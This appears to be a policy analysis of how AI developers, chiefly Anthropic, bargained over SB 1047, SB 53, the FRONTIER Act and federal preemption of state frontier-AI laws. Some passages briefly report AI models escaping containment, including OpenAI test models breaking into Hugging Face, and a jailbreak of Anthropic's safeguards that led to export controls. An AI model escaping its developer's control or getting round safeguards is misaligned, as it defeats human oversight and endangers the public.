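In April 2007, ten weeks after USCAP's launch, the Supreme Court ruled in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. The EPA then had to decide whether they endangered the public, and in December 2009 it found that they did. That finding led to limits on emissions from new cars, and the agency also planned to require permits for large factories and power plants. Such rules would have offered no free allowances and probably less trading, so a company could expect to pay more for the same emissions cut than under a cap-and-trade system.

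The House climate bill would have removed much of this threat. It would have stopped the EPA from using several of the Act's main tools against greenhouse gases on climate grounds, including national air-quality standards and permits for new plants. It would also have suspended state caps on the same emissions from 2012 to 2017. Environmental groups that backed the bill were therefore giving up a fallback, since the EPA could not have used those tools if the cap had turned out to be too weak.

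But companies could also hope to avoid EPA regulation without accepting a cap. In June 2010 Senator Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, proposed a resolution to cancel the EPA's finding without replacing it. It narrowly failed, 47 to 53, five months before elections. EPA rules also take years to write, and companies can fight them in court. So the threat of EPA rules gave companies a reason to join USCAP, but a weaker reason to stay once the bills in Congress became expensive.

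### State laws and sudden federal orders

State AI laws are harder to escape because some are already in force, and a developer that wants to stop new ones has to win in one legislature after another. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois are so similar that complying with all three probably costs little more than complying with the strictest. Developers have more to fear from future laws, which is why Lehane, in his "reverse federalism" plan, warned states against adding much more.

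The federal government became a second source of pressure in June 2026, when alarm that Anthropic's models could carry out cyberattacks led to the export controls on them. Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, points out in *Congress Should Do Something* that in practice Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 from the public altogether. Bullock calls this a de facto licensing regime that relies on powers Congress never designed for AI and gives the company no due process.

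A developer that would normally oppose a blocking power might prefer one with written rules to one without them. But this pressure is less dependable than that of state laws, because the administration can apply it to one company and spare another. A developer may therefore decide that good relations with the White House protect it better than a new law would.

### When Congress has overridden state technology laws

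Congress has often had to decide who should regulate a new technology. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) found that Congress preempted state law for three main reasons: conflicting state laws were breaking up a national market, one state was about to impose its rules on everyone, or the subject needed federal expertise.

| Technology | What prompted Congress | What Congress did |
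|---|---|---|
| Air travel, 1958 | Fatal crashes between military and civilian aircraft flying under separate rules | Created one federal system for the airspace |
| Car emissions, 1965–67 | California's limits, then proposals in New York, Pennsylvania and elsewhere | Set federal standards and let only California seek a waiver |
| Nutrition labels, around 1990 | A wave of state labelling bills | Passed strict federal rules that states could enforce but not change |
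| Genetically modified food, 2016 | Vermont's labelling law, with bills pending in about half the states | Replaced state rules with a much weaker federal one |

For drugs, medical devices and nuclear power, the need for expertise mattered more. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, which few states could afford.

The car industry is the best example of state laws pushing companies to bargain. Manufacturers first opposed California's limits, then argued that California was a special case that other states did not need to copy. They asked for national standards only when other states began considering their own. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that federal regulation is most likely when its supporters can make a deal with companies that fear many state rules more than any single federal rule. The best time for such a deal is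 after conflicting state laws have started to spread but before they become entrenched.

Fear of state laws can lead to a federal law, but that law may be weak. Food companies asked for preemption in both labelling cases and got strict rules in the first and weak rules in the second. In the first, the George H.W. Bush administration was sceptical of preemption until legislators offered tough rules and a role for the states in enforcing them. In the second, most experts thought genetically modified food posed no additional risk, so the case for a strict rule was much weaker.

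The study mostly describes occasions when Congress acted, so it can't show how often Congress failed to act under the same conditions. USCAP's companies, for example, feared both EPA regulation and a patchwork of state climate programmes, but still got no federal law.

When their study appeared in September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins thought that state AI laws had not caused the chaos that people feared. They cited a count by New York University's Center on Tech Policy, which found that 41 states had passed 107 laws relating directly to AI in 2024. Most were narrow, such as bans on AI-generated sexual images of children, and only Colorado had put extensive duties on developers. Fu and Phillips-Robins considered universal preemption unnecessary but saw a good case for federal rules on the development of the most advanced models, which is a national industry. Three states have since enacted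 frontier laws, but those laws are so similar that they have created little of the conflict that usually prompts Congress to act.

### From a bare moratorium to bills with federal rules

The first serious attempt at preemption offered almost nothing in return. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing nearly all AI-specific laws for ten years. *AI Federalism* (Bullock 2025) describes how supporters renamed the provision a "temporary pause", shortened it to five years, added exceptions and tied it to federal broadband money. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Like Murkowski's resolution, the provision would have removed the threat of regulation without putting a law in its place, but it lost by a much wider margin.

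Republicans tried again in November 2025, seeking to add preemption to the annual defence bill. They dropped the attempt, as *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reported, and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, called the measure "controversial". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

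Later proposals offered more in exchange:

| Proposal | State laws it would override | Duration | Main federal rules | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May 2025 | Nearly all laws specific to AI | Ten years, later five | None | Removed by the Senate in July 2025 |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models | Three years | Safety plans, incident reports, independent evaluation | Discussion draft; the sponsors reworked its frontier rules into the FRONTIER Act |
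| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | State rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | No expiry date in the sponsor's summary | Similar duties, plus emergency orders to stop a model | Referred to House committees in July; revision announced in November |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, scope unpublished | Unpublished | Duty to prevent catastrophic risks, power to block a release | In negotiation, with no public text by mid-September |

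None of these had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

The June draft was a compromise between Obernolte, a Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Trahan, a Democrat. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that it went further than the state laws in some ways, for example by requiring large developers to hire a federally licensed evaluator every six months. But preemption would have weakened the incident reporting rules in New York and Illinois, which give companies 72 hours to report. The draft would have given them 15 days for most serious incidents, as California does.

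Safety groups objected mainly to the preemption. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Carson's group bought advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought a national standard should provide at least as much protection as the state laws it preempts.

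It was also unclear how much state law the draft would have overridden. Bullock expected courts to consider a law's effects as well as its stated subject. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let states do. By the same reasoning, a state law about chatbots might be overridden if a company could comply only by changing how it trained its model. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly have overridden parts of a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material.

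The sponsors responded with a much narrower clause in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would preserve laws protecting minors, laws on how people use AI, and laws that apply to every industry. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk. The clause also targets existing laws, and the summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples.

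This change helped child-safety groups but made preemption worse for AI safety groups. The June draft would have overridden many state laws for three years. The July summary covers fewer laws, but they are the ones that most directly regulate frontier developers, and it mentions no end date. The narrower clause could also split the coalition that twice defeated preemption, because groups that care about children or consumers have less reason to fight a bill that leaves their laws alone. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

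The FRONTIER Act would also limit sudden federal orders. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing where the Secretary had to justify the order, then go to court. Federal officials could not restrict a model on those grounds in any other way. The bill would therefore limit improvised intervention in AI much as the House climate bill would have limited the EPA, though an order based on some other danger might still be possible.

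The last row of the table describes talks among Thune, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee. Stan (2026) wrote in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* that developers could challenge a blocked release in federal court and that the negotiators had not agreed on how much power to give the government. The House sponsors were still revising their bill. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service.

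At the start of this period, OpenAI asked for preemption and Anthropic opposed the moratorium. They have since moved closer together, as OpenAI came to accept mandatory national rules and Anthropic circulated a draft bill with a preemption clause. Neither Lehane, in his September post, nor Amodei, in his November essay, committed his company to the FRONTIER Act.

Supporters of preemption went from offering no federal rules in 2025 to discussing a power to block models in 2026. They probably did so partly because the states kept their authority. In 2025 Republicans needed votes from at least seven Democratic senators to overcome a filibuster, and after the 99–1 vote they were unlikely to get them without offering something in return. But the models had also become more alarming. Trahan attributed her support for the June draft to Mythos, and one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors cited the escape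 of OpenAI's models that same week.

### What safety groups lose by trading away state authority

Suppose a developer spends $50 million a year complying with state laws. It spends $40 million on tests, audits and other protections, and $10 million on filing similar paperwork in different states. A single federal law that required the same protections would save the developer that $10 million.

Suppose complying with state laws costs a developer $50 million. The developer would accept any federal law that replaced them and cost less, but it would much prefer one that cost $5 million. Safety groups can insist on protections that cost the developer $40 million only because it will otherwise keep paying to comply with the state laws. The three existing state frontier AI laws are so alike that replacing them with one federal law may save little on paperwork. If so, a developer that pushes hard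 for preemption is probably more interested in avoiding future state laws.

The larger problem comes later. Suppose the $40 million federal law passes, and three years afterwards more dangerous models convince several states that developers should spend $80 million a year on protection. What happens next depends on what Congress wrote into the law:

| Type of federal law | Developer's yearly saving at first | Yearly cost in year four if Congress does nothing more |
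|---|---|---|
| Permanent preemption | $10 million | $40 million |
| Preemption that expires after three years | $10 million | $80 million or more |
| Federal floor | Little or nothing | $80 million or more |
| Permanent preemption, with an agency that can raise standards | $10 million | Whatever the agency requires |

Under permanent preemption, the developer has no reason to negotiate in year four, because it will go on paying $40 million if the talks fail. Bullock made a similar argument against the 2025 moratorium, saying that if Congress bans state laws first and promises to write federal rules later, it removes its own political incentive to write them. A weak federal law would have a similar but milder effect.

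A strong enough federal law could still justify giving up state authority, though. Bullock argued in 2026 that states lack the staff and expertise to regulate frontier models well. Illinois's law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for audits, and developers pay their own auditors, so auditors may compete to be the least demanding. In California, Elon Musk's company xAI complied with SB 53 by publishing a plan that Bullock considers cursory. He would accept strong federal rules that replaced state rules on exactly the same subjects, but he judged the June draft's preemption too broad to justify the trade.

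### A floor, an expiry date or a stronger agency

A federal floor, which states could exceed, would preserve the most pressure on companies to bargain, and the Center for American Progress (2025) recommends the Clean Air Act as a model for one. But developers have less reason to support a floor because it gives them little of the uniformity they want. Anthropic would therefore give up more under the floor Amodei prefers than under a single national standard, provided that the exceptions he leaves room for stay small.

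Congress could compromise on preemption by following its approach to car emissions. The Clean Air Act lets California seek federal permission to set stricter standards, and since 1977 Congress has let other states copy them, so manufacturers face at most two sets of rules. Congress could let one state exceed the federal AI standard and let the rest choose between the two. Developers would get most of the uniformity they want, and safety groups would keep one state legislature that could respond to new dangers.

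An expiry date gives developers uniform rules at first and brings them back to negotiations later. Its value to safety groups depends on what expires. An expiry clause can repeal one section of a law or the whole law, according to Duke University (2022). If only the preemption lapses, the federal duties remain and states can add to them. If the whole law lapses, the public may be left with neither federal nor state rules. In the June draft, the time limit applied to the preemption.

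Three years is a long time in AI. In November 2025, Bullock noted that ChatGPT had not been released three years earlier, and suggested that a two-year limit might be short enough. Congress can also keep extending a time limit. In 1998 it barred new state taxes on internet access for three years, then renewed the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. A time limit therefore works best if supporters of state laws are still organised when it expires.

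An agency could raise standards without waiting for Congress. Under the June draft, the Commerce Department could have set a minimum quality for safety plans, which might have stopped a company from complying with a few vague pages. The FRONTIER Act would require a new Under Secretary of Commerce to write minimum requirements for those plans within 180 days, though Trahan's office describes the authority as "narrow". The Under Secretary could also raise the law's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, so that it covered fewer developers. The summary doesn't mention a power to lower them.

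How strict such an agency is would depend on who runs it. Bullock pointed out that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. A company that dislikes a federal rule could lobby a single office, rather than having to persuade a state legislature to change a law. Fu and Phillips-Robins warn, however, that a single national regulator can also become a bottleneck, a common criticism of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Developers that want preemption to avoid regulation may therefore face more of it than they expected.

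Combining the FRONTIER Act's narrow clause with the June draft's three-year limit would deal with much of the bargaining problem. States could keep protecting children and consumers, and the agency would have time to build expertise. Because preemption would expire after three years, developers that opposed stronger federal rules in the third year would have to consider what states might pass once it ended.

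## What was conceded in SB 1047, SB 53 and Anthropic's 2026 draft bill

When a federal law replaces state laws, how well the public is protected depends on the federal law's provisions, and developers bargain over those too. Anthropic has left the fullest record of such bargaining. It asked for detailed changes to California's SB 1047 in 2024, endorsed SB 53 in 2025 and circulated a draft federal bill in 2026.

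### The changes Anthropic sought in SB 1047

Early versions of SB 1047 would have let California act against a developer before anything went wrong. A company training a very expensive model would have needed a safety plan that gave "reasonable assurance" against a catastrophe, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. It would also have had to certify its compliance every year and be able to shut the model down. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have reviewed these certifications, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The Attorney General could have sought penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, and a court could have ordered the developer to delete the model.

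Anthropic (2024) responded on 23 July with a letter to the chair of the Assembly's Appropriations Committee. The company did not support the bill as written, but promised to if legislators made every change on a long list. It mainly asked them to drop most "pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to punish inadequate precautions when no catastrophe had occurred. Large developers would still have to publish safety plans, but the state would not decide what went into them. Before a catastrophe, the state could act only if a company had no plan, ignored its plan or lied about it, or if a disaster was imminent. After a catastrophe, a company whose poor plan had contributed to it would share liability for the damage, even if someone else had misused the model.

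Anthropic's reason was that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own safety plan was less than a year old, and the company had found many ambiguities when applying it to one product launch. It argued that a new agency that had never trained a frontier model might require the wrong precautions, whereas liability would let developers, who knew the most about precautions, choose their own.

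Liability has a weakness, however, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $500 billion in damage. Its own expected loss is at most $200 million, so it would refuse to spend $1 billion on a precaution that removed the risk, even though the precaution would prevent $5 billion in expected damage. Liability is also no use against a disaster that leaves nobody to sue. In a LessWrong discussion of the letter, one commenter found the passage on deterrence "particularly concerning".

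In August legislators adopted some of Anthropic's changes and rejected others. The right-hand column follows the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the text that both houses passed, and Anthropic's own account of the amendments:

| Anthropic's request | Final bill |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but another state agency took over some of its powers |
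| End most enforcement before harm | Narrowed, but the Attorney General could still ask a court to intervene |
| Make the quality of a safety plan count in deciding liability | Adopted |
| Remove references to perjury | Developers submit a statement of compliance |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident, instead of 72 hours | Rejected |
| Drop the checks that cloud companies must make on large customers | Rejected |
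| Protect only whistleblowers who report false statements or breaches of a safety plan | Rejected |
| Remove a catch-all category of catastrophic harm | Rejected; "other grave harms" stayed in |

The most important losses were the specialist regulator and much of the power to penalise a developer before harm occurred. Under the final bill, the large percentage fines applied only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Legislators also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", so a developer had to take the care a sensible company would take, rather than provide assurance that its precautions would work.

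But the bill still restricted developers considerably. It prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and it kept the shutdown requirement. The audit rules became stricter. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had proposed requiring outside audits from 2028, but the final text required them from 2026.

### Anthropic's final letter and the veto

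In its letter to Newsom of 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". The company had promised support only if legislators accepted all its proposed changes, so it went further than promised when it called the bill probably beneficial. It listed the bill's advantages and drawbacks to help Newsom decide, but did not ask him to sign it, and urged the state to avoid overreach if the bill became law.

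Anthropic's remaining worries were mostly about enforcement. The Attorney General could still seek a court order before any harm had occurred. A state agency could set binding requirements for auditors, who would then judge whether a developer had taken "reasonable care". Anthropic feared that together these rules might restore the detailed supervision it had opposed. Both worries concerned things it would later propose nationally: the power to stop a model early and outside evaluation. The same letter predicted that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, so the change is not necessarily opportunistic. Anthropic published its proposal for compulsory testing 22 months after the letter.

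The August amendments won over few of the bill's opponents. OpenAI publicly opposed the bill within a week. House Science Committee Democrats (2024), who had already criticised the bill, acknowledged that the amendments made it clearer and more flexible but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct". Opposition also grew in the state Senate, where the vote was 32 to 1 (Longterm Wiki, *SB 1047*) on the May 2024 version and 30 to 9 on the weaker final version (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*). Companies had lobbied hard between the two votes, so opposition might have grown even more without the concessions.

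Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, objecting that it regulated models by their size rather than by how risky their use was. None of Anthropic's proposed changes addressed that objection, since the company wanted to keep the $100 million threshold and let a state agency raise it. If Newsom gave his real reasons, the bill's supporters had weakened its enforcement without resolving the objection that led to the veto, and refusing to compromise would not have saved the bill either.

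### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but its main duties apply only to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, when they add safeguards and how they protect their models from theft. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The state can fine a developer that fails to publish the required documents, makes false statements, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework.

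| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Any that spend over $100 million on computing for one model | Those with revenue over $500 million |
| Basic duty | Take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Release of a dangerous model | Prohibited if the risk is unreasonable | No general prohibition |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
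| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Catastrophe | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |

The maximum fines are now much smaller. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of $100 million for a first harmful violation and $300 million for a later one. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which a company with $5 billion in annual revenue earns in under two hours. Such a company probably worries more about bad publicity than about the fine.

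SB 53 is closer to what Anthropic requested in July 2024 than any version of SB 1047 was. Companies decide what goes into their safety plans, the deadline for most incident reports is 15 days, and there is no Frontier Model Division and no duty on cloud companies to check their customers. But SB 53 has no equivalent of the rule on liability after a catastrophe, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. In its letter to Newsom, the company had warned that with transparency alone, developers could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and risk only public disapproval. SB 53 penalizes companies for breaking their promises but not for making weak ones, so it lacks the stronger incentives that Anthropic described as essential in 2024.

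Amodei's explanation is that Anthropic had prepared a stronger draft and that the bill's author had to satisfy another large company. That may be true, but he does not identify which provisions the compromise removed. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported more generally that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after technology companies lobbied against it.

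According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the final amendments to SB 53 stopped cities and counties from making their own rules for frontier models and ended the public disclosure of risk assessments for models that developers use only internally. Developers now send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. The loss of public disclosure looks more serious since July 2026, when OpenAI models still in testing broke into Hugging Face.

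Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments to SB 53 also narrowed who was eligible for whistleblower protection. The law's main protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers a danger may not qualify. Anthropic had asked for narrower protections in SB 1047, but there is no evidence that it asked for this change in SB 53.

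These amendments appeared only days before the committee considered them, and its staff warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. But Anthropic knew about at least one of them when it endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, since its announcement listed the confidential summaries among the bill's requirements.

Anthropic did not make its endorsement conditional on further changes. It said it would prefer federal rules but did not want to wait for them. It also suggested that, in time, developers should disclose more about their tests and regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changed. The sponsors, among them Encode and the Secure AI Project, had already accepted the compromise, and a large coalition of labour, civil society and AI safety groups supported the bill. The concessions secured a law, but the technology trade associations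 still opposed the bill or demanded more changes.

### The federal draft of 2026

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had written and had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who confirmed that the draft represented Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework and called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

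Anthropic's 2026 draft bill would let the government block a model's release or use if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators would assess each developer periodically, and the developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

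Members of both parties had introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July, almost three months earlier. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged Anthropic's draft much weaker:

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | The Commerce Secretary, subject to a hearing and court review |
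| During the dispute | The model stays available unless the court orders otherwise | The Secretary can suspend it for 45 days at first |
| Evaluators | Register with the department and certify themselves | Must meet federal requirements |
| Updating the rules | No power to set standards for evaluators or for safe models | An official writes minimum requirements for safety plans |
| State laws on frontier AI | Overridden, including any power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Overridden on transparency, audits and incident reports |

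Hashim credits Anthropic's draft with good provisions on companies' security, and with dealing better than the FRONTIER Act with models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. Escapes had been the most prominent AI incidents of the summer, so handling them better was a substantial improvement. But the government would have had difficulty acting on what it learned about these dangers, because its power to stop a model was so narrow.

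### Who should have to prove that a model is dangerous

The harshest criticism concerned that power. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case in court, separate from the evaluator's findings. The judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm an order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom Hashim quotes, pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. A judge would surely consider that harm anyway, since the department's whole case would rest on it, but only the developer's lawyers could point to an explicit instruction in the law.

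Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the company was trying to strike a balance. In the statement Mowshowitz reproduces, he said courts should act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent dangers at work, but that the power was substantial and needed protection against abuse. He conceded that the bar must not be "so high that the power never gets used". Mowshowitz answered that workplace safety law is stricter than Cimino's comparison suggested, because the government can obtain a temporary order without first notifying the employer.

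Amodei defends court review by arguing that agencies become more rigorous, and may end up stricter, when they have to justify their decisions. This is a good reason for court review, but not for keeping the model in use until the review is over. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would also have to justify an order, at a hearing and then in court, but the model would already be suspended. The Secretary would therefore have the same reason to prepare a careful case.

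The draft also fits poorly with Amodei's comparison in June between frontier models and aircraft, which have to pass tests before they carry passengers. Amodei maintains that the draft was meant to follow his essay and the company's published framework exactly, but it would have let a developer release a model unless the government proved that the model was dangerous.

Anthropic had a particular reason to fear a government that could act alone. Masnick wrote in Techdirt that a jailbreak, a way around the models' safeguards, triggered the export controls of June 2026, and that the government learned of the jailbreak from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Mowshowitz, quoted by Hashim, concluded that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it feared a government too weak to enforce rules on everyone. Hashim thought Anthropic had clearly written the draft to protect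 itself from a capricious administration.

This explanation is persuasive, but the fear was reasonable. Officials with a grudge could use a blocking power to ruin a company without making anyone safer. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by requiring hearings, short time limits and new findings for each renewal. Anthropic could have asked for similar protection without requiring the government to win in court first.

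Calvin went further and argued that the draft would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model than it is under existing law. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a clause that barred every other agency and official from suspending a model. Cimino said the government would keep its export controls and other national security powers. These two accounts seem to conflict unless an export control does not count as a suspension. That distinction would matter a great deal in practice, because Anthropic had effectively withdrawn Fable 5 in response to an export control.

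### The $1 billion threshold

Cimino defended the draft's threshold by noting that it came directly from California law. SB 53 does contain the same numbers, but it uses them to define which risks a developer has to assess and disclose, while the draft would use them to determine when the government could intervene. A high threshold does limited damage in a disclosure law, because a company that studies how its model might kill 100 people will probably notice how it might kill 20. But if the same threshold applies to the power to block a model, the government could be unable to stop one that was likely to kill 20.

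The word "imminent" narrows the power further. If a model escaped from its developer's computers during a test and did little harm, officials might reasonably fear that the next version could do far worse, but they would struggle to show that a disaster on this scale was about to happen. Mowshowitz thought that the threshold was too high and that the attack on Hugging Face had made it easier for critics to explain why. In reply to such complaints, Cimino accepted that it was probably time to re-evaluate the figures.

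### Evaluators and rules that cannot change

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI objected to letting evaluators certify themselves. He argued that without licences or standards, they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The draft's ban on fees that depend on the result would not prevent this, because an evaluator paid a fixed fee still wants the developer to hire it again next year and can expect to lose the work to a more lenient rival if its report is too harsh. Illinois's audit law has the same weakness.

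The problem is worse when the government relies on the same evaluators. Mowshowitz noted that an evaluator picked by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company. If that evaluator missed a danger, the Commerce Department might never have enough evidence to go to court.

Cimino answered that Anthropic wanted states to keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a company can shut its models down. The company planned to rewrite the draft to make this clearer. State standards could stop the race to the bottom that Bullock described, but only in states that adopted them, and developers might look for evaluators elsewhere. In November Amodei proposed a better remedy, which was compulsory testing by government agencies or organisations that they license.

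Hashim also criticised the draft for giving the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or to define what makes a model safe. The draft would have overridden state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules. He found this indefensible in a company that expects such rapid progress. He quotes Nat Purser of AVERI, who thought that a law overriding many state safety laws should at least create federal rules that "can evolve in time". The omission contradicted Anthropic's own advice, since it had asked for adaptable rules in its 2024 letter to Newsom and again when it endorsed SB 53.

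In the post that 凤凰网 translated, Amodei replied that Anthropic never meant the draft to be a complete law, or even the opening of negotiations over one. Some congressional offices had asked to see the company's framework in legislative language, and he told his staff to write it that way to show that Anthropic was serious. He expected several authors to combine it with other texts over a long process. Anthropic's policy team was also drafting legislative text for his ideas on pacing, which took longer because they were so new. He admitted that Anthropic was wrong to package the text to look like a finished bill.

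Legislators who see a safety-minded company ask for a weak blocking power, even in an incomplete draft, may assume that anything stronger is extreme. Mowshowitz accepted that a circulated bill need not contain everything its author wants, but thought Anthropic's was a poor starting point. Hashim especially criticized the timing, because the FRONTIER Act's sponsors had asked for more in July, before the summer's incidents increased public support for strict rules.

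### Anthropic's retreat on preemption

Anthropic conceded the most on preemption. Its draft would have overridden state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, while leaving child-safety and civil-rights laws in place. The draft was much like the FRONTIER Act in this respect, but it would also have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

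Cimino said that since 2024 Anthropic had wanted Congress to override state safety laws only in exchange for "a very strong federal standard". He thought the draft already favoured the states where it was ambiguous, but admitted that the language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz welcomed the promise but still considered the position unacceptable, because the federal standard in the draft was not very strong. Anthropic's own condition supports his objection, since the draft had no standards for evaluators, no power to update the rules and a blocking power that was hard to use.

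Amodei later went further than Cimino and called the preemption text too broad. He said he had not read it because Anthropic was not seriously trying to pass the draft. If it had been, he wrote, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington discussing it, much as he had worked on SB 1047. That may be true, but congressional staff had no way to know it, because Anthropic's lobbyists had given them the text and the company then publicly described it as policy Congress should enact.

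In his essay of 30 November, he moved closer to the critics by preferring a federal floor and a broader blocking power. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, noted that the essay appeared as Democrats prepared to take control of Congress in January. Criticism, new evidence of danger and a better chance of passing a strong law could each explain the shift. Whatever the reason, critics of the October draft obtained public commitments that they can hold Anthropic to before any legislator had introduced the draft.

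### Concessions that leave the protection intact

USCAP's negotiators could offer a company free allowances to win its support without raising the cap on total emissions. AI laws have no equivalent cap, so if a legislature exempts one developer from audits, no other developer has to undergo extra audits to make up for it. These laws protect people through the duties they impose, so removing a duty usually removes some protection.

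Most of the concessions in these three texts are therefore more like weak offsets than free allowances. SB 53 has no outside audits, no shutdown requirement, no general ban on releasing a dangerous model, and nothing in their place. How much the public lost depends on how well those rules would have worked. If Anthropic was right in 2024 that officials did not yet know what to require, some of the lost rules would have produced paperwork and little safety. That argument is weaker for the shutdown requirement, which would be useful whichever testing method proves best.

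Some concessions, such as removing rules unrelated to safety, weaken a bill's protections little or not at all. Early versions of SB 1047 regulated how companies priced computing power and access to models, and Anthropic asked legislators to delete that section because it did not reduce catastrophic risk. A state can also safely drop a rule that duplicates a federal one, as long as the federal rule remains in force.

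Exempting small companies can also work, depending on how the law defines "small". Suppose a start-up has $2 billion from investors, no revenue, and a new model that cost $300 million to train. SB 1047 would have covered it fully, because that bill's threshold was based on training cost. Under SB 53, the start-up has to report serious incidents and publish basic information, but it does not need a safety framework, because its revenue is below $500 million. Its model could still be as dangerous as one from OpenAI or Google. A revenue-based exemption protects the public only while companies with little revenue cannot build the most dangerous models. An exemption based on training cost is safer, although it also becomes riskier as training gets cheaper.

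Of the concessions, public money comes closest to a free allowance. SB 1047 included a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster to support research and innovation. If the legislature had funded it, CalCompute would have given universities and start-ups something valuable without weakening any developer's duties. But the opponents with the most to lose from the bill were the largest developers, and CalCompute was unlikely to change many of their minds.

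A government could offer those developers something similar by paying for their evaluations. This would shift the cost to taxpayers, as free allowances did. It could also make the evaluations better, because an evaluator's findings may depend on who pays, whereas the amount of carbon dioxide a cap allows does not depend on who owns the permits. If a public agency chose and paid the evaluators, they would have less reason to please the developer.

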